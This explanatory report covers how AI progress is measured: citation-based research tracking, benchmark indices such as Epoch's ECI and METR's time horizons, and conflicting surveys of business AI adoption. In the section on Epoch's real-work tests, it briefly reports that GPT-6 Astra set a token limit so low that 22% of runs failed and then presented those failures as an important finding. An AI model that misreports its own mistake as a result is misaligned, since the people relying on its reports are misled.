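Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The chart shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), so more departures could cause a fall even if arrivals stayed the same. Zeki assumes that people remain at their last known residence until new information appears. Many people update their profiles late, so the estimate for the last year may miss some recent moves and could change as profiles are updated.

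LinkedIn, which also supplies data to the AI Index, has a similar limitation. Its members write their own profiles, so any count of AI workers based on those profiles depends on who uses the site and which skills they list.

### Following a single research topic

Totals for the whole field can hide rapid change in one part of it. *Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021) describes a prototype for following individual topics. An analyst picks 10 to 20 important papers on a topic and looks them up in CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers by their citations. The cluster with the most of these papers represents the topic. The analyst uses it to measure how fast the literature is growing and to see which countries and organisations contribute. The analyst also reads papers in the cluster to find a common benchmark and records how the best score has changed.

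The method worked well for re-identification, the task of recognising the same person or object in footage from different cameras. Twelve of the 14 starting papers fell into one cluster, which grew by 40% a year from 2010 to 2020, with Chinese institutions well ahead. Publications levelled off in 2020, but performance on the chosen benchmark had nearly doubled since 2018, an improvement that a paper count alone would not show.

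For speaker recognition, all 15 starting papers were in the same cluster. The method failed for image synthesis because the relevant papers were spread over several clusters. An analyst could combine clusters, but would have to judge which ones belong. FUSE, a US intelligence research programme that ran from 2010 to 2017, aimed to automate the detection of new technologies from papers and patents. The CSET prototype is less ambitious, and people still choose the papers and benchmarks.

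### Research that companies don't publish

Bibliometric methods can only find published work, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. Industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, but Stanford HAI attributes only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 to industry, down from 19 in 2022. The six exclude papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven papers on the list and Microsoft to five, so the count of six understates companies' role in published research.

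Counting every joint paper would still miss research that companies don't publish. Hung suggests that the falling American share of AI papers may partly reflect researchers leaving universities for companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. A company that assigns more people to a problem but stops publishing the results will have a lower paper count even though it is doing more research.

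## Turning benchmark scores into a record of capability over time

Companies that stop publishing their research still publish test scores, because good scores help sell a model. Outsiders can also run many of the tests themselves. Benchmark scores are therefore one of the fullest public records of what AI models can do, but they are hard to turn into a trend because the tests keep changing along with the models.

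### What a score depends on

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public data behind AI forecasts. According to the paper, a score depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts or software used to run the test, how much computing the model may use to answer, and the judge that marks the answers. Changing any of the other factors can change the same model's score.

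Part of GPT-6 Astra's recent lead over older models on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 99.9%, probably comes from how the models were tested. According to the software company MindStudio, OpenAI ran Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but compared the result with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from this difference. Using the adapter may well be fair, since people who use Astra in a product such as ChatGPT probably get the same benefit.

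A result can also change after the test is over. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, although their answers had not changed. Earlier models' results fell less, so the correction also made the trend slightly flatter.

The choice of judge matters most when there is no single right answer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a task in which AI models had to design a bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge who looked only at the picture would have given it a much better mark than one who opened the 3D file. The Center built an automated judge that opens the files as a client would, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.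 Costa also cites research in which the same answers got different scores when a different AI model marked them.

### Why one test can't carry a long trend

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. At that rate, a record from 2020 to 2026 would need two to six successive tests.

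A test can also become easier over time. MMLU, long one of the most common benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. As *How Do You Measure AI?* in Communications of the ACM explains, a model has an advantage if its training data included the questions and answers, which is called contamination. The longer a test has been public, the more copies there are for developers to collect by accident, so contamination can look like steady progress.

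Faulty questions can hide progress. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a perfect model scores about 94%, and a model that scores higher was probably trained on the key. Faults can also raise the scores of models that make mistakes. XSum, a benchmark for summarising news articles, includes reference summaries that misstate the articles. A common way of marking the test compares a model's summary with the reference, so it favours models that make similar mistakes.

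Researchers respond to these problems by replacing the test, which breaks the series of scores. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has different questions that demand more reasoning. It also offers up to ten answers instead of four, so guessing alone would score about 10% rather than 25%. A model that gets 90% on the old test and 75% on the new one has not become worse, and its 75% can't be compared directly with another model's 85% on the old test.

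There are two main ways to build a better record of AI capability over time. Epoch AI puts many tests on a common scale, while METR measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people take to do them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its general capability. In mid-2026 Epoch AI calculated it from 41 benchmarks. The formula is the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI has used to estimate training compute from scores:

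expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), starts from the idea that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%. The S-shaped curve makes scores level off gradually near those limits. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. It makes no assumption about release dates or training compute, so the index has no built-in upward trend.

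Epoch AI illustrates the formula with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | ECI points from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

Now suppose that one model took only WeirdML and scored 39%, and another took only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. They have no test in common, but the formula can still compare them. Solving it for capability gives C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α, so:

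- first model: 145.4 + ln(0.39 / 0.61) / 0.08 ≈ 140
- second model: 145.4 + ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 0.21 ≈ 150

The second model is ten points more capable. This comparison works only because other models have taken both tests, and their scores show how much harder one test is than the other. For example, if a model scores 62% on one test and 27% on another, and both tests have a slope of 0.1, the second test must be about 15 points harder.

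The slope also determines how much an error in a score changes the estimate. Near the middle of the curve, a score that is five percentage points too high raises the estimate by about 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML but by only about 1 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, so no estimate relies on a single test.

The formula does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so these have to be chosen, as with temperature scales. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 means nothing on its own, but a ten-point gap should represent the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale.

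#### Recent values

In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By 11 November, Bogaart and colleagues reported 169 for Astra and a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days before. That record was higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted.

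Astra's ECI score rose three points between the two reports, although it was the same model. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so each new batch of results can shift older scores. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, but that moved the stronger models' scores by only about one point on average, so new test results may explain most of the rise. Subtracting Astra's old score from Fable 5.2's new one gives Fable 5.2 a lead of eight points, but the lead should be nearer five if both scores come from the same date, so ECI scores need to be reported with their dates.

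The new method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, along with their probabilities. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change was made to justify the uncertainty estimates better and to allow direct comparisons between models. For example, the probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 is 99%, but for Claude Opus 5.5 it is 72%. A chart of only the central values would not show this difference in certainty.

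A single index also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee found that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks with a score of 170, but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

#### What can distort the index

Some scores come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards. It has no similar way to correct for developers tuning their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the index overstates how close their models are to the leading closed ones.

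Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies a weakness in how the new method treats perfect scores. The statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers it to 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% implies a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while lowering the score to 99% would imply 46 points. An AI model's other scores reduce the effect, but the best models have the most 100% scores, so this choice matters most for the newest part of the trend.

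### METR's time horizon

METR's scale has a unit that people can understand without knowing any benchmark. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the main steps, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add details from the public data:

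1. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt each of its 228 tasks against the clock, typically about four times per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid times, so METR uses an expert's value instead.
2. It runs each model about six times on each task. Software marks the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
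3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in minutes, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Each model has its own a and b. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = a/b. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, log₂ t is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, and the same model's horizon is about 26 minutes. A model reported to handle "two-hour tasks" may therefore be reliable only on much shorter ones.

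The horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, not how long the model works, which is usually several times shorter. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model can be reliable on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knows the project would be faster.

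#### Equal steps that aren't equally hard

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length, measured by how long it takes a human, adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between length and difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose about as METR assumes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

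Their version was better than METR's at predicting results they had held back from the fitting. GPT-4's horizon was only about four minutes, so its successors had to cross the flat region, and the plot probably exaggerates how much they improved while doing so. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

#### The ceiling

METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only with enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent growth rate of the horizons METR measures, that interval covers more than ten months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few very long tasks and that more of the human completion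 times for them are guesses than for shorter tasks.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The original series ends with that update. METR had never promised to cover every model, and as of the summer it had not published time horizons for prominent releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The title of METR's 20 November update describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models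 were weaker at judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but people would need days or weeks to complete them under timed conditions, so METR has to estimate more of the human times. This makes the top of the scale less certain than the bottom. METR's judgments of new models can also rest on other evidence. For example, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that software can check, based mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

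### Linking an old version to a new one

METR had already changed its tasks once, in January 2026, moving from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. The change reduced the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Costa measured the effect by taking the seven models with results on both versions and fitting a straight line that predicts the logarithm of each new horizon from the logarithm of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old scale therefore becomes a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 7 / 1.206 = 5.8 months. The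 confidence interval gives a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months. METR's own figures give a similar ratio, 109 / 89 = 1.22.

An analyst who joined early results from the old version of a benchmark to late results from the new one would see progress appear to speed up at the join, even if nothing about the models had changed.

If anything, Costa's estimate is probably a little low, because it treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors in them tend to pull the slope down. The larger problem is the small sample. With only seven models, Costa calculates, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if it is about 25% or more. To detect a 10% distortion, which would turn a doubling time of seven months into 6.4, METR would need about 31 shared models. The same test on MMLU and MMLU-Pro would need 23. Both figures assume that the extra models would be as noisy and as widely spread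 as the existing ones.

The link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro also depends on how the scores are expressed. Using raw percentages for six shared models, Costa found a slope of 1.312, which suggests that the new test widens the differences between models. With log-odds, the ln(score / (1 − score)) used in the ECI formula, the slope was 0.976, close to 1. Log-odds suit percentages better because a gain from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a gain from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. But with only six models, this comparison could easily miss a real distortion on either scale. The two tests also measure somewhat different skills, so no formula can convert a score on one into an exact score on the other.

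Costa proposes planning the link before changing the test. Evaluators would choose a panel of models, called anchors, and run them on both versions. The anchors should come from different developers and range from weak to strong, because similar models reveal little about the slope. Open-weight models are especially useful as anchors because evaluators can keep running downloaded copies, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model.

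#### Using one scale to extend another

Some forecasters use the ECI to extend METR's time-horizon series past its ceiling. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 and Fable 5.2 scores 174, a difference of 24 points, or 4.8 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, that gives Fable 5.2 a horizon of about 64 hours. The estimate falls to 37 hours if a doubling takes six points and rises to 146 hours if it takes four. METR trusted its measurements only up to 16 hours, far below all three estimates, so there is little to check them against.

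*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data from inside AI companies. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. The comparison shows that a horizon from one set of tasks can't be applied to another, but not that METR's measurements on its own tasks are wrong. METR chooses tasks that have clear instructions and can be marked automatically, and has found that models do worse on messier ones.

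### Controlling the conditions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI centre at NIST, has tried to combine several of these improvements. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, described by Costa, CAISI estimated general capability from several tests, using the same family of statistical methods as Epoch AI. It also held constant the software around the models and the number of tokens they could use, included tasks it had kept private, and reported what the whole run cost.

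Using the same software and budget for every model means a better set-up can't account for a higher score. Keeping the tasks private makes it unlikely that a model was trained on them. Reporting the cost shows whether a model did well only by using more computing power. However, a fixed set-up may suit some models better than others, and outsiders can't check private tasks for faulty questions.

These statistical methods can't make up for a lack of data either. Costa cites simulations in which they gave unstable rankings when there were few models or the models were very similar. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman, still lists how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations as an open question.

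### Comparing the index with real work

Even a well-linked series shows only how models do on the kind of task it includes. To see how well scores carry over to jobs, Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. Epoch AI marked each piece of work against a list of requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

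Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. The requirements that models failed were often the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

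Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, again marking the work by hand (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI. The test is strong evidence that leading the index doesn't make a model good enough for Epoch AI's own work. It is weaker evidence about work in general, since the tasks and standards all come from one small research organisation.

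Model rankings also depend on the mix of tasks in the test. SemiAnalysis built the GDPx benchmark from 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November, although the model did badly at software engineering. A test with more programming tasks might have put another model ahead.

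Tests of real work also change from one version to the next. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on four others, its average is 68%, and dropping the first task lowers that average to 60%. To compare scores from before and after such a change, evaluators must recalculate the old ones without the dropped task.

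## Measuring how many firms and people use AI

Benchmarks don't measure how many people or firms use AI, so analysts also track adoption rates. An adoption rate is the share of firms, workers or people who use AI, under a stated definition of use and for a stated period. Published rates vary widely. In September 2025 the US Census Bureau put the rate for American firms at just under 10%, while McKinsey's worldwide survey that year gave 88% for organisations. Even within the United States, two surveys from November 2025 gave 41% and 78%.

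### What each source counts

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three American surveys. The Census Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and gets about 20,000 responses in each two-week round. Economists question adults online about their work for the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS). The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta polls business executives for its Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU).

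McKinsey asks people about the organisations they work for. Ramp (2026), a payments company, instead uses software to read customers' card records, receipts and bills, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which the firm paid for an AI product. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms with at least ten employees.

| Source | Sample | What counts as use | Period | Late 2025 | Latest |
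|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | About 20,000 US firms per round | AI in any business function (until autumn 2025, in producing goods or services) | Past two weeks | 10% (old wording), 18% (new) | 19.8% (May 2026) |
| RPS | 5,000–6,000 US adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for one's job | Current use | 41% of workers | 43% (early 2026, sister survey) |
| SBU | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven AI technologies | Current use | 78%, weighted by employment | Same |
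| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries (2026) | Regular use in at least one business function | Current use | 88% | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |
| Ramp | Over 85,000 US customers | Any payment for AI | One month | 46.6% (December) | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Eurostat | European firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight AI technologies, for any purpose | Current use | 20.0% | Same |

McKinsey's rate is high partly because an organisation counts as using AI if just one department does. If an organisation has ten departments and each independently has a 20% chance of using AI, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real departments influence one another, so the true figure would be lower, but large organisations still have many more chances to qualify than small ones. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations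 with revenue above $1 billion.

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) also warn that people may pose as executives to collect the fee in paid internet surveys, which is how they describe McKinsey's. The Atlanta Fed doesn't pay its respondents and recruits them by telephone, which lets it confirm their jobs. Yotzov and colleagues contrast McKinsey's 88% with a Census figure of about 9% to show how much survey design matters. But their 9% appears to be an employment-weighted figure from February 2024, so the almost tenfold gap also reflects more than a year of growth in AI use. The gap was still about ninefold in autumn 2025, when both figures were recent.

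The SBU's 78% is based on a broad definition of AI. Executives could choose from seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with robots and no chatbot may count as an AI user. The rate for text generation with language models was 54%. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found that a little more than half of firms had invested in AI. This differs from measuring use, since a firm can use free tools without investing anything.

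Workers know their own habits better than their employers do, but they can overlook AI inside other software, as the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore treat their worker figures as a lower bound. They recruit from an online panel, which is not a random sample, though earlier RPS results on employment, hours and pay were close to those from government surveys. Their figure of 43% for early 2026 covers workers aged 18 to 67, a slightly different group from the usual RPS sample, so it is weak evidence of a rise from 41%.

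The measured share of workers who use AI also depends on the period covered. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the past week and 12% had used it every day. Allen cites another survey in which 33% of the workers who use AI did so daily. The equivalent RPS figure is close, at 12 ÷ 41, or 29%. About 50% of the population used generative AI outside work.

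### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 5 workers each and 5 firms with 400 workers each. AI is in use at 15% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones. Counting each firm once gives:

(95 × 15% + 5 × 40%) ÷ 100 ≈ 16%

Weighting by employment means counting each firm by its number of workers. The small firms have 475 workers and the large ones 2,000, so the rate becomes:

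(475 × 15% + 2,000 × 40%) ÷ 2,475 ≈ 35%

The second figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The share who use AI themselves could be much lower.

The American economy is about as lopsided as this example. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but provide 56% of jobs. In the 2018 Annual Business Survey, fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but the rate was just over 18% when weighted by employment (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023, *AI Adoption in America*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment, based on a special set of BTOS questions that about 117,000 businesses answered between November 2025 and February 2026.

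The SBU's 78% is 60 points above the BTOS rate. Allen thinks that sampling and weighting probably explain much of this gap, but weighting raises the BTOS rate by only 14 points in the Census Bureau's own figure, which suggests that they explain less. Most of the rest must come from the questions, the people who answer them and the firms that agree to take part. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the special BTOS questions, and nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered. Among respondents, 10% to 11% don't know whether their firm uses AI. If all their firms used it, the rate would still be only about 29%.

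Employment-weighted results from surveys of firms can also be checked against surveys of workers. The share of workers who use AI on the job can't exceed the share employed at firms where someone uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 23% of firms, with 41% of employment, have at least one worker who uses AI. But in the RPS, 41% of workers use AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, which is hard to believe. The RPS includes government employees and the self-employed, whom the BTOS leaves out, but they are probably too few to explain the mismatch. Either firms don't know about much of their workers' AI use, or the RPS overestimates it.

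Weighted and unweighted rates are easy to mix up. A Census summary of the special questions puts AI use at 18% for all firms and 52% for finance. The ordinary BTOS rate for finance and insurance was 33.9% in May 2026, so the 52% must have been calculated differently, most likely by weighting firms by employment. Comparing 52% with 18% would suggest that finance firms are almost three times as likely as the average firm to use AI, but the unweighted figures show they are less than twice as likely.

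### The change in the Census question

In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. It wanted to measure substantial use and exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. By this definition, the share of businesses using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group. Goldschlag illustrates the difficulty of defining AI use with a business that uses AI only to automate customer service, which is not using it in the same sense as a business that needs AI to make what it sells.

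Many respondents had trouble with the question. In interviews with the Census Bureau, some said it did not apply to them because they did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or managing projects.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question's wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose at once from about 10% to 17% or 18%. Under the old wording, the share had been rising by about four points a year, or a third of a point a month, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording. An economist at the Bureau who worked on the survey opposed the change because it meant starting a new series.

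In the new series, the rate of AI use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that in August the rate ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

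The new wording raised rates proportionally more in some industries than in others. In manufacturing, the rate went from about 5% to 12%, an increase of 159%. In professional services, it went from about 23% to 33%, an increase of 47%. The smallest and largest firms had the highest rates under the old question, but the smallest no longer stand out under the new one. An analyst who missed the change in wording could wrongly conclude that AI use had jumped in manufacturing and that the smallest firms had fallen behind.

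### How much the wording explains

Before the change, researchers had wondered why 35% to 40% of American workers used AI when only 5% to 7% of firms did. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that the survey question caused most of this gap. Some researchers had concluded instead that firms were slow to adopt what their workers already used.

Its evidence comes from Eurostat's survey, which gives firms a list of eight technologies and records what they use them for. Of the EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it for production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting. The share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is therefore about five times the share that use it for production. In early 2025 about 7% of American firms used AI for production. If the same ratio held in the United States,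 34% would have used it for some purpose.

The new Census question tested this prediction. The measured rate rose, as predicted, but only by a factor of about 1.7, to half the predicted 34%. A prediction based on the last result under the old wording, 10%, would have been 45%. The St. Louis Fed suggests that firms recall more uses when a survey lists specific technologies than when it asks a single general question. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as Eurostat does, makes little difference.

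Another likely reason is that American firms interpreted the old question loosely. If only 21% of the firms that now report using AI used it for production, about 4% of all firms should have said yes to the old question. But 10% did, so many of them were probably already counting AI used in marketing or administration. The wording explains much of the puzzle, but the test doesn't support the St. Louis Fed's stronger claim that the puzzle was mostly an illusion.

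### Did the Census Bureau undercount?

For almost a year before the change, Ramp had accused the Census Bureau of undercounting businesses' use of AI. The official rate had more than doubled since early 2024, so Ramp was wrong to write in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that it "refused to budge". But Ramp was right that the question missed AI in finance, sales and customer service, and the Census Bureau's interviews showed the same problem.

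Ramp's own figure, 46.6% in December 2025, may still not be right for the whole country. The new wording had raised the Census figure from 10% to 18%, which closed only eight of the 37 percentage points between it and Ramp's. In March 2026, Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put Ramp's rate at 50.4% and the Census rate at 18.9%.

The remaining gap is probably due in large part to Ramp's customers having chosen a payments service that promotes its own use of AI. Ramp calls this "a fair criticism". The mix of industries among its customers can't be the main reason, because the gap is just as wide within industries. In the information sector, Ramp's rate was 79.9% in September 2026, while the Census rate was 39.7% in May. In retail, the rates were 49.9% and about 14%. Four months of growth could not account for such large differences. Ramp's customers must differ from other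 firms in the same industry, unless the Census Bureau is still missing more than half of all users.

Ramp also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, so its figure may understate AI use among its own customers while overstating it among American firms in general. It also counts subscriptions that nobody uses, which can make the figure too high. Its sample has grown from about 50,000 firms to more than 85,000, and if newer customers are more likely to use AI than older ones, the rate will rise even if no firm changes what it does. Tracking a fixed group of firms would show how much of the rise comes from firms adopting AI.

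Figures on Ramp's customers are already being presented as figures on all firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has added 14 of Ramp's series to FRED, its free database of economic statistics. Its announcement, *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), said that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, though it directed readers to FRED's notes on how well Ramp's customers represent the country.

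Ramp's data also has a series break. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported Ramp's April figures as 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. Ramp then changed how it tracks the two companies. Its next monthly release, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, put OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points, and Anthropic at 41%, up 2.5 points. Those changes imply revised April figures of 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic. Under the new method, OpenAI was still about a point ahead in the month when Anthropic was reported to have overtaken it.

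The share of firms that pay for AI, even when correct, is a poor measure of how much they use it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October the top 1% of firms paying for AI spent a median of about $10,200 per employee, while the median firm spent $16.32, yet each firm counts as one adopter. Spending figures can also change after publication because some transactions reach Ramp late. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised the July figure for the top 1% from about $7,400 to $8,000. Payments also don't show what employees do with the tools, and only AI companies' usage logs could provide that information.

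Anyone measuring AI use from spending data must also choose whether to count businesses that have ever paid for AI or only those that paid during a given period. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* calls the first group "adopters" and the second "users". A firm that bought one month of ChatGPT in 2023 and then cancelled remains an adopter, so cancellations can lower the number of users but not the number of adopters. Ramp's "adoption" corresponds to JPMorganChase's "users".

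### A check against company filings

American public companies must file annual reports with the financial regulator and can face legal penalties for misleading statements in them. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used these reports, instead of surveys or payments, to measure AI use. They pulled out the paragraphs that mention AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business).

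They then averaged the scores by industry and compared them with the other sources. The correlation was 0.76 with the BTOS for 2023 and 2024, and 0.87 with Ramp for 2025, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence that all three sources rank industries in roughly the same order. It doesn't show that any source's overall rate of AI use is right, because doubling every BTOS figure would leave the correlation at 0.76. The higher correlation with Ramp also doesn't show that Ramp is more accurate than the BTOS, since the two comparisons cover different years and Ramp's correlation for 2023 was only 0.72.

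The same filings can also give very different adoption rates for large American companies, depending on how adoption is defined. In 2025, 11% of S&P 500 companies scored 5, 21% scored at least 4, and 82% scored at least 2, which includes companies that were only exploring AI.

### Comparing countries and years

Whether the United States or Europe appears to use AI more depends on which figures an analyst compares. The old BTOS rate of 10% covers firms' use of AI in production, while Eurostat's rate of 20.0% for 2025 covers use for any purpose. When Bick and colleagues compared use in production on both sides, they found rates of 7% in the United States and 4% in the EU. Their worker surveys, which asked the same questions everywhere, found that 43% of workers in the United States used AI, compared with 32% in six European countries.

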